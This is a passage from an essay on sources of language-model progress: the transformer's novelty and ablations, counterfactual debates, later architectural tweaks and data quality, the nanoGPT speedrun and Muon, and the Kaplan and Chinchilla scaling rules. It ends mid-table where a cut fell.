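### What Vaswani and colleagues added

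Vaswani and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, the transformer was the first model to turn one sequence into another using only self-attention to represent its input and output, without step-by-step recurrence or convolution. The claim has to be this narrow because Parikh and colleagues had already classified sentence pairs without recurrence, and ConvS2S had translated without it.

"Attention Is All You Need" also introduced some new components. It changed an existing form of attention only by dividing the dot products by the square root of the key length. It split attention into several smaller operations, called heads, that run in parallel and can pick out different relationships between words. And it marked each position with a pattern of sine and cosine values.

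To see what mattered, they changed the settings of the smaller transformer and measured the BLEU score on English-to-German translation each time.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model (6 layers, 8 heads) | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys a quarter as long | 25.1 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| 2 layers | 23.7 |

Using one attention head instead of eight, with the same amount of compute, lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points. Replacing the sine and cosine pattern with learned position vectors, which ConvS2S had used, made almost no difference. Removing dropout, an older technique, lowered the score more than either change. By this test, the new components were useful, but their effects were small.

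The experiments didn't include a version with recurrence or convolution in place of self-attention, so they don't show how much the central decision to use self-attention contributed. They also didn't include one without residual connections or layer normalization. The closest thing to a test of the decision is the comparison with ConvS2S on the German test set, where the base transformer scored 27.3 against 25.2 with about a third of the training compute. But the two systems also differ in many other ways.

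### Who contributed what

All eight authors appear as equal contributors, in random order, and a footnote lists what each did. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformers. Noam Shazeer proposed scaling the dot products, using multiple heads, and encoding positions with sines and cosines. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones built and tested many variants. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote much of a new codebase, which according to the footnote greatly improved the results.

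The early idea looks less decisive in the authors' later recollections than in the footnote. Uszkoreit had been thinking about self-attention since around 2014. After the 2016 paper he wanted to try it on longer texts, but his co-authors preferred to put what they had into Google's products. He found new collaborators, but their first translation models were no better than an LSTM. Then Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined, and wrote his own version of the code, which did much better. Uszkoreit has said that mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced people, before they show any promise.

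Much of the rest was trial and error. Gomez remembers the team trying every combination of tricks and modules, and sometimes finding that a strange result came from a mistake in hiding later words from the model. At an NVIDIA panel, Jones said that they had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised when it got better. Another team could have had the same idea, built a mediocre version and reasonably concluded that it didn't work.

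### How new it was

When the transformer was being developed, Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, was skeptical that attention could do most of the translation by itself, and a Google colleague told Jones he wasn't sure it would work. In hindsight the idea looks natural to pursue, and *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper about translation software, calls it "a natural line of investigation".

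The independent writer Gwern Branwen tries to make the design look natural on purpose. His *You Could’ve Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial in which each method fixes a weakness of the one before:

- Count which words tend to follow short sequences of words. This fails on combinations that never occurred in the data.
- Represent words as vectors, so that what the model learns about "queen" also helps with "king", and let a neural network make the prediction from a window of a few words.
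- Slide the same small set of weights along the text (convolution), then space the weights out to reach further.
- Let every position influence every other through fixed learned weights, adding residual connections so that deep versions will train.
- Let each word generate its own weights for its neighbors, which gives a dynamic convolution.
- Let each word weigh every other word by how well the two match. This is self-attention, and with position information and several heads it is nearly a transformer.

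Gwern calls the last of these steps the trickiest, because it isn't obvious how to get from dynamic convolutions to queries, keys and values. A dynamic convolution uses only the current word to produce, say, seven weights for the seven nearest words. Self-attention needs a weight for every word in a text of any length, and each weight depends on both the current word and the word being weighted. He suggests that the tutorial might start with a network that selects a single word, then introduce the idea of using the others as well.

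Researchers had taken the step of comparing pairs of words by 2014, because they were working on translation. Translators already think about which source word corresponds to which target word, so the comparison was an obvious thing to try. Bahdanau has recalled that the method worked very well on the first attempt. Parikh and colleagues also took their motivation from word alignment in translation. Historically, the harder step was to believe that the same mechanism could replace the recurrent network it had been supplementing.

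Gwern's imagined route to the transformer doesn't show that anyone else was close in 2017. MLP-Mixer, his example of fixed weights between all positions, dates from 2021, and the best-known dynamic convolutions for text date from 2019. Gwern says the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error, and that retracing the actual steps would not be enlightening.

The transformer's components were only modestly new as a set. Dropping recurrence was bolder, but Gehring and colleagues had done that too, a month earlier. Nobody else had built a network deep enough to translate that used only self-attention to carry information between positions. That was a real departure, though a smaller one than in the usual story of a design without precedent.

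### Gwern and Christiano on a world without transformers

In late 2021 Gwern argued about the transformer with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI progress to be fairly gradual. Christiano didn't count the switch from LSTMs as a dramatic jump, because he thought the measured effect wasn't that big. Gwern replied that recurrent networks were a separate family, not "a tweak or two away from Transformers", and that they stopped making good use of extra compute at around 100 million parameters.

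Gwern thought that without transformers, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent counterpart to GPT-3 and found that it went nowhere. Other companies would then not have built large language models in imitation, and the field would have plateaued. He thought this was evident because no greatly improved recurrent network had appeared. The argument fits his more general view, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that progress consists of "stacked sigmoids", in which each method improves quickly and then levels off. A smooth overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next method in time.

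Christiano answered that the counterfactual "depends on what other research people would have done", and that nobody can observe this. LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, so he asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where attention never caught on, or one where everyone used it without thinking of self-attention. Christiano thought that Gwern might be right about some versions of the counterfactual, but that an implausible version was less interesting than what really happened.

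Christiano is right that the lack of progress on recurrent networks by 2021 is weak evidence, because once the transformer was public, people who might have improved recurrent networks had a good reason to work on transformers instead. Gwern's limit of 100 million parameters also had exceptions. In early 2017 Shazeer and colleagues described recurrent language models with up to 137 billion parameters, although the models used only a small fraction of their parameters for any one word. But Christiano doesn't show that the delay would have been short either. He only says that one has to specify what is missing.

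Shazeer's view falls somewhere between the two. On the NVIDIA panel he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. People could have carried out the industrial revolution with steam, he said, "but it would just have been a pain".

### What happens if one piece is missing

Suppose Shazeer had taken a different corridor and the Google project had failed in spring 2017. Other researchers would still have had everything published before then. Gehring and colleagues already had parallel training, position vectors and attention between the source and the translation, and would only have needed to replace their convolutions with self-attention. Kaiser and Gomez, who merged their own project into Uszkoreit's, would still have been looking for an alternative to LSTMs. The delay would probably have been one or two years.

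That guess depends heavily on how likely each group was to succeed. If two groups each had a one-in-three chance per year, the chance that neither had succeeded would be 44 percent after one year and 20 percent after two. If each had a one-in-ten chance, it would take more than three years for success to become more likely than not. The lower figure isn't absurd, given that the Google team's first attempts were no better than an LSTM and that its members credit a few unusually skilled people with the improvement. But each year, cheaper hardware would have made failed attempts less expensive, and parallel training would have become more attractive.

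If nobody had thought of self-attention by 2017, the transformer could have taken another year or two. Researchers would still have had attention between two texts, but they would have had to notice that it could also be applied within a single text. This scenario departs further from history, since Vaswani and colleagues cite four groups that had already used self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarization. Translation would probably have moved to convolutional networks in the meantime, so the loss from the delay would have been smaller than a comparison with LSTMs suggests.

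The 2014 paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio is a clear case of multiple discovery. Without it, the idea would have been delayed by a few months at most, plus whatever time it took someone to apply it to translation. Bahdanau has said that about a month and a half after the paper appeared, he saw one by Alex Graves with exactly the same idea, reached from a completely different motivation. A paper on "memory networks" by Jason Weston and colleagues had a similar mechanism.

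Gwern's long plateau would have required all of these people to keep failing for years, which is possible but much less likely than the loss of any one team. A reasonable estimate is that others would have taken one to three years to develop the transformer, while the evidence suggests they would have taken months to develop attention.

### Recurrent networks since 2021

Since Gwern and Christiano's exchange, much better recurrent networks have in fact appeared. RWKV and Mamba, both from 2023, carry a memory of fixed size from word to word, as an LSTM does, but can train in parallel. The trick is to keep the memory update simple. Suppose each step multiplies the memory *h* by a number and adds another, and that both numbers depend only on the input. Two steps in a row then give

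*a*₂(*a*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂),

which has the same form as a single step. The hardware can therefore combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through 128 words in about seven rounds. An LSTM can't do this, because its gates depend on its previous output.

The 2025 study *xLSTM Scaling Laws* found the redesigned LSTM competitive with transformers, which suggests that at least one other route leads to similar performance. The AI researcher François Chollet said that many designs from different directions now roughly match the transformer, according to a reader who quoted him in a discussion of *Were RNNs all we needed?*, a 2024 paper on simplified recurrent networks. He concluded that architecture isn't fundamentally important and that the data matter most. But his opinion is about the designs that succeeded. The ordinary LSTMs in Gundlach and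 colleagues' experiments fell further behind as compute grew, so the choice of architecture matters in at least some cases.

If several designs can do what the transformer does, a field without it would have had more chances to find another. But the people who found the alternatives already knew about the transformer, so they knew that very large language models were worth building and had a standard to aim at. Some also borrowed from it directly, as in the redesigned LSTM, which stores keys and values in a matrix, much as fast weights do. Gwern's *‘RNN’ directory*, a reading list, includes a 2024 paper on distilling hybrids of Mamba and attention, and another on closing a "recall gap" in recurrent language models. Gwern had argued in 2021 that a revival of even simpler networks came from people asking how much of a transformer they could remove.

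The boundary between transformers and recurrent networks has become less clear. *Attention as an RNN* (Feng et al., 2024) shows that attention can be treated as a special kind of recurrent network. This makes it harder to argue that recurrent networks were a dead end and that only a separate family could have replaced them.

The competitive alternatives came six years or more after the transformer, but this is weak evidence of a long delay, because for most of that time few people had much reason to look for them. Their basic trick is also older than the transformer. In November 2016 Bradbury and colleagues published the quasi-recurrent network, whose gates depend only on the input, so most of its work can run in parallel. Without transformers, a company that wanted to train a very large language model in 2018 could have tried that design or ConvS2S. Gwern, in imagining a failed $10 million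 experiment, assumes that the company would have stuck with ordinary recurrent networks.

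## Small changes to the transformer and its training data since 2017

A current transformer differs from the 2017 design in dozens of small ways, and it is trained on better text. Few people would call any one of these changes a deep insight. But if their gains multiplied, which they often don't, ten changes with a compute multiplier of 1.25 each would together give a multiplier of about 9, roughly the gap between the modern transformer and the LSTM in small experiments.

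### Three of the changes

Rotary position encoding changes how the transformer represents word order. The 2017 transformer adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector before the first layer. Rotary encoding instead modifies the queries and keys inside every attention operation. It splits their numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the word's position. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per position, and a query and a key both start as the pair (1, 0). If their words are three positions apart, the dot product after rotation is cos 30°, or 0.87, whether the words are at positions 2 and 5 or 102 and 105. The dot product depends on the distance between the words, so what the network learns at the start of a passage also applies at the end.

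The normalization step has moved. Let *x* be the vector at a position and *F* an attention operation or the small network that follows it. The 2017 design and the usual modern one are

*x*(new) = Norm(*x* + *F*(*x*))

*x*(new) = *x* + *F*(Norm(*x*)).

In the modern version, *x* itself passes from layer to layer without rescaling. Many developers have also replaced layer normalization with RMSNorm. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the numbers and then divides by their spread, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction.

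A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with several, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A layer with eight experts might store the parameters of all eight but run only two of them on each token. In early 2017, before the transformer was introduced, Shazeer and colleagues described very large recurrent models that worked this way.

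### Testing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5 percent, so these are very weak models.

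| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each operation instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a gated version of each layer's small network | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Other estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7, and its benefit probably depends on text length. Mixture-of-experts is hard to test in such a small model, partly because the router has to learn to spread tokens evenly. Gundlach and colleagues relied on published comparisons and estimated its gain at no more than 2.

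### Why the separate gains don't multiply

The modern transformer differs from the Retro Transformer, the team's approximation of the 2017 design, in its activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from these four changes gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55, but the team measured 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Both figures include a factor of about 6 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later changes.

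Gundlach and colleagues suggest the explanation is that components suit the networks they come from. Similarly, a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. If the changes instead fixed the same weakness, removing one component at a time from a modern network would make the separate gains too small, because the remaining component would still fix that weakness. The following invented numbers show how much compute a network needs in each case, with and without two changes, A and B.

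| Version | A and B fix the same weakness | A and B suit each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 130 |
| A only | 105 | 170 |
| B only | 105 | 160 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

When changes A and B fix the same weakness, removing either one raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.05. Multiplying the two factors gives a predicted combined gain of 1.10, but the actual gain is 2. When A and B work better together, removing each one separately gives factors of 1.6 and 1.7, for a predicted gain of 2.7, but the actual gain is only 1.3.

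Interactions between changes make it hard to credit any one of them. If two changes fix the same weakness, whichever the field adopts first gets nearly all the credit. If each helps only when combined with the other, a team that tried just one would probably have dropped it. The optimizer Adam, for example, suits some networks better than others. It saves compute in transformers, but the developers of the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers.

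Some of the shortfall also comes from the method of measurement. Gundlach and colleagues got the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 from fitted scaling lines, but got 2.7 and 5.9 from individual training curves. On a logarithmic scale, the four tweaks make up 14 percent of the total gain over the LSTM under the first method and 56 percent under the second. So at this tiny scale, the tweaks together contributed either much less than the switch to transformers or slightly more. At larger scales the switch contributes more, because only its gain grows with compute.

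### Better training data

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied models and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo 2, and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of these, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs for each. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by their losses.

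At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the improvement in data since 2019 gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the improvement in model recipes gave 3.7. The two effects on scores were largely independent, since adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data accounted for 88 percent of the variation. But the joint compute gain was smaller than the product of the two multipliers. The researchers estimated it at a factor of 1.57 per year, which compounds to about 15 over six years, while 12.0 times 3.7 is 44. Independent effects on a score give compute multipliers that can be multiplied together only if the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute.

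The researchers warn that the results may not hold for large models. Bad text harms a small model more because it has less capacity to waste, and heavy filtering may leave a large model with too little text unless it is trained on the same pages many times. Some changes to the model help only at larger scales or on longer texts, or mainly make it possible to use more compute. The benchmarks also favor certain kinds of data. Training on the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, though the Pile's sources might well have helped on a programming test.

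Evidence from larger runs suggests a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though Li, Fang and others, who ran the comparison, claim a tenfold gain for their own dataset. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), by Hans Gundlach, also covers attempts to reproduce GPT-2. A later model matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, versus an estimated 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, so part of the saving came from using fresh text. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, was worth a factor of two to four.

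Better filtering of training data doesn't fit well as either a deep insight or an incremental tweak. The idea behind a modern filter is modest, since it may be just a small classifier that predicts which web pages will improve a model. Anyone with a large scrape of the web can test such a filter by training small models on the pages it keeps, so if one group hadn't found a particular filter, another probably would have within months. Yet filtering may have saved more compute in total than all the architectural tweaks combined. Most of that saving comes from repeated work on extracting text, removing duplicates and choosing pages, and "insight" describes that work poorly even when it saves a lot of compute. Paying experts to write training examples fits the two categories even less well, because the gain depends largely on how much a company spends.

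### Amodei's multipliers and Byrnes's total

In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described progress as a stream of compute multipliers. He wrote that leading companies often find small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He guessed that the total had reached about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that changes to the core learning method have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the corrected rule for balancing model size against data.

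Thirteen small advances that each multiply efficiency by 1.2 make a tenfold gain together, so a company could match one of Amodei's rare large advances with a year or two of small ones. But if their combined gain fell as far short of the product of the individual gains as it did for the four changes in the Retro Transformer, the company would need about 16 small advances by the training-curve measurement, or 56 by the fitted lines. It therefore matters whether a multiplier was measured on top of everything already in use or in isolation.

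Byrnes multiplies three rough factors to get a total of about 9, or around 30 percent a year. He allows 3 for mixture-of-experts, because recent versions are more refined than the ones behind the usual estimate of 2. He allows less than 1.5 for all the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues considered, and 2 for methods they didn't consider. He separately counts better data, methods for handling long texts, software tuned to particular hardware, and training after the main run, such as instruction tuning, though he thinks many of these are important.

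Amodei counts more kinds of improvement. He explained a multiplier of 2 as getting the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, a measure that reflects almost any change that helps. He explicitly included ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware.

Byrnes suspects that some of this is double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips, and communication problems between them lower utilization to 40 percent. If its engineers get utilization back to 60 percent, the training run becomes 1.5 times faster, and the company might record a multiplier of 1.5. But utilization is only back where it started, so anyone who also counts the new chips at full value counts the same gain twice.

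Byrnes reads Amodei as implying a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, since fourfold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold. Several readers objected that Amodei had given a current rate and may think progress was slower before. Another reader listed many published methods that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, though some were outside the period they studied. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he had already raised his own estimate, which was originally between three- and fivefold, after comments on an earlier version. Amodei presumably also knows of methods that companies haven't published. So tenfold may well be too low, but a total in the thousands is hard to reach without including data, hardware-specific work or the transformer.

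### FlashAttention and savings in time

FlashAttention is the clearest example of something that Amodei's description includes but Byrnes's total leaves out. In a passage of 4,096 tokens, each attention operation computes scores for about 16.8 million pairs of positions. A straightforward program writes all those scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those again to average the values. The arithmetic is quick, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory.

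FlashAttention works through the scores in small blocks, which fit into a much faster memory on the chip, and keeps only running totals. In the earlier example, the exponentials for the five words at "fence" were 1, 20.1, 1, 1 and 2.7. A first block of three words gives a total of 22.1, and the last two words bring it to 25.8. The program keeps a matching running total of each value times its exponential, then divides one by the other at the end. The result is the same average as before, but the full table of scores never goes to main memory. (Real versions also rescale the totals along the way to keep the exponentials from becoming too large.)

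FlashAttention's compute multiplier is only about 1, but Byrnes reports that the original version made some training runs three times as fast. One of his readers thought the threefold gain applied only to attention. If attention takes 30 percent of the training time, tripling its speed makes the whole run 1.25 times as fast. If it takes 80 percent, as it might with very long texts, the whole run is 2.1 times as fast.

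Savings of this kind are limited because a chip's utilization can't exceed 100 percent. Another reader collected utilization figures from published training runs, which rose from 30 percent on a single processor in 2019 to about 40 percent on 16,000 processors in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work in between, but much of it went into offsetting the communication overhead of using more chips. A measure based on FLOPs doesn't count this work, and a comparison of utilization over time doesn't show most of it.

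### The nanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, programmers have competed in the nanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text that competitors may not change, using eight H100 graphics processors. The public log, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), describes every record, so it is an unusually complete account of how small changes add up.

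| Record | Main change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | Four changes to the network | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with much longer passages | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 18 | Lower cap on the model's output scores | 3.57 → 3.4 | 1.05 |
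| 41 | A refinement of Muon | 2.358 → 2.345 | 1.01 |

By March 2026, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record cut the time by less than 5 percent. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from mid-2025 that saved between half a second and four seconds each, for a total of 28 seconds.

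METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by how original each step was, with help from an AI coding tool. Steps it rated shallow or moderate gave a speedup of about 21-fold, and deeper steps contributed only a further factor of 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. Many tweaks together can therefore match the gain from an insight, since 21-fold is within the range of estimates for the transformer at modest budgets. However, METR rated the step rather than the idea behind it. For example, it counts the switch to FlexAttention as shallow because the contributor mostly adopted a software library that others had built. Ideas that contributors took directly from existing papers and libraries gave 6.7-fold, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented gave 1.6-fold. The speedrun therefore partly measures how fast people can apply ideas that the field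 has already developed.

The Muon optimizer is the only step METR called a breakthrough, yet four of the first twelve records gave a larger speedup. Muon gave a 1.26-fold speedup when it was introduced, or 1.63-fold if one includes two later records that improved it or spread its work across processors.

In a second competition, for a model with 350 million parameters, the same small improvements appear as a single large one. Its second record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, because Keller Jordan, who runs the speedrun, had scaled up the nineteen improvements accumulated in the smaller competition. Those had given a 15-fold speedup there, so most of the gain carried over to a model nearly three times as large.

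Most of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that changes that save time without saving FLOPs gave only about a 1.1-fold speedup, because the starting code already included FlashAttention and similar software. The speedup from these changes would have been larger with older starting code.

If one person hadn't found a given change, someone else probably would have soon. By early 2026, four records credited AI agents as well as people, and one agent found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that its agents were very good at tuning and combining methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Improvements that can be found by searching through known options don't take long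 to find. Losing one of them would set the field back very little, though losing all of them would set it back as much as losing a major advance.

Many of the speedrun's improvements also went into nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In January 2026, Karpathy said he could train a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold reduction came from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for core learning methods and 2.5 for software. His guess illustrates how several smaller improvements could combine into a very large one.

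### Whether the gains survive in larger models

Jordan agrees that some speedrun methods are unlikely to work at scale. Of these methods, Muon has been tested most thoroughly. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns the errors from each training step into changes to the parameters. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, adjusts the size of the change for each parameter separately, while Muon treats the parameters in a matrix together. Muon breaks the proposed change into independent directions and makes them all about equally strong, so even if one direction starts out 100 times weaker than another, the matrix moves by about the same amount in both.

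Jordan and his collaborators worked out many of the idea's details in an earlier speedrun for image recognition. They took the method of equalizing directions from theoretical work by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which built on Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018.

Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers such as Muon were up to twice as efficient as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared carefully tuned versions of AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data to match the best alternatives at the smallest size, but only about 1.1 times as much at the largest. If that trend continued, the advantage would soon disappear in larger models.

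In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the decline was avoidable. When they adjusted the learning rate and another setting correctly for each model size, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. A 2026 paper, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, reports a multiplier of 1.55 for Muon over AdamW and nearly identical scaling exponents for the two. On this evidence, Muon's gain does not depend on scale, unlike the transformer's.

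The disagreement is about very small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss looks like a 40 percent change in compute. By the same arithmetic, compute multipliers of 1.1 and 1.4 correspond to losses only about 1.2 percent apart.

Later work suggests that Muon keeps some advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a gain of only about 10 percent for the usual version of Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20 to 30 percent for a modified version, and more in longer runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon.

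Training on less data doesn't always take less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison with equal amounts of data, but AdamW won on the language models when both had equal training time. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the time in those small runs. The speedrun's developers put the extra time for a more efficient version at under 2 percent.

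## The corrected rule for balancing model size against training data

Besides choosing a network and an optimizer, a developer has to decide how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. For about two years, most developers of large language models made them too big for the amount of text they used. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected the rule for balancing the two, which let developers train better models with the same compute and the same kind of network.

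### The two rules

Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens therefore uses

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

If *C* is fixed, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's size to a telescope's aperture and its training data to the exposure time. Increasing either brings out finer detail, so the problem is how to divide a limited budget between them.

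*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues later trained more than 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it.

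| | Kaplan rule (2020) | Chinchilla rule (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size grows as | *C*^0.73 | *C*^0.50 |
| Best amount of data grows as | *C*^0.27 | *C*^0.50 |
| With 1,000 times more compute, the model becomes | 155 times larger | 32 times larger |
| With 1,000 times more compute, the data becomes | 6.5 times larger | 32 times larger |

At the typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the first rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The second gives about 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

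Hoffmann's team reached the new rule in three ways. The most direct was to fix nine compute budgets, train models of many sizes on each, and see which size had the lowest loss. Another was to fit a formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the floor, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* and looking for the *N* with the lowest loss gives

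*N*^(α+β) = (α*A*/β*B*) × (*C*/6)^β,

so the best model size grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is exactly 0.5. The team's fitted values were 0.339 and 0.285, which give 0.46. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* later refitted the formula to the same experiments, and its values give 0.51.

Other researchers have also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays fairly constant, though they disagree about its value. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) puts it at about 25. The difference matters little, since by Epoch AI's version of the formula, missing the best ratio by a factor of two wastes about 4 percent of the compute, and missing it by a factor of ten wastes a little under 40 percent. This also helps explain how a wrong rule could go unnoticed.

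### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would make better use of the same compute. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, against 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It beat Gopher on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects and on all but four of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. It also took about a quarter as much computation to run as Gopher.

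According to the fitted formula, Chinchilla improved on Gopher because it was trained on more data. Gopher's loss above the floor is about 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from too little data and only 0.05 from too few parameters. Chinchilla's is about 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from too little data and 0.08 from too few parameters.

The comparison wasn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of text. The team also had only these two runs at large scale. But they had predicted the result from smaller runs, so it persuaded people in a way that another fitted line might not have.

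The correction ranks very low in conceptual novelty. Chinchilla has essentially the same architecture as Gopher, and Kaplan and colleagues had already asked how to divide a compute budget and answered with a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the exponent. The correction ranks much higher in downstream capability, because it raised a broad exam score by more than seven points at equal compute, which few changes to the network have done.

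### Why the first rule was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues drew their conclusions from models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, many of them under 100 million. They did not count the parameters that store the word vectors, because excluding them made the results fit cleaner lines. These parameters can be most of the total in a small model, though they hardly matter in a large one.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) estimates how many word-vector parameters models of different sizes have. A model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million for word vectors, while one with 1 billion has only about 47 million. From the first model to the second, the true size grows about 180-fold, but Kaplan's count, which leaves out word vectors, grows 1,000-fold. Kaplan's count therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does.

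To check whether this could explain the error, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, leaving out the word-vector parameters. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which fit of the formula they used, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the word-vector parameters.

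In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used larger models and found two more causes. They started from a close copy of the 2020 procedure and corrected it step by step. The right comparison for their starting exponent is 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured before adjusting it to 0.73 for the effect of batch size.

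| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 procedure | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
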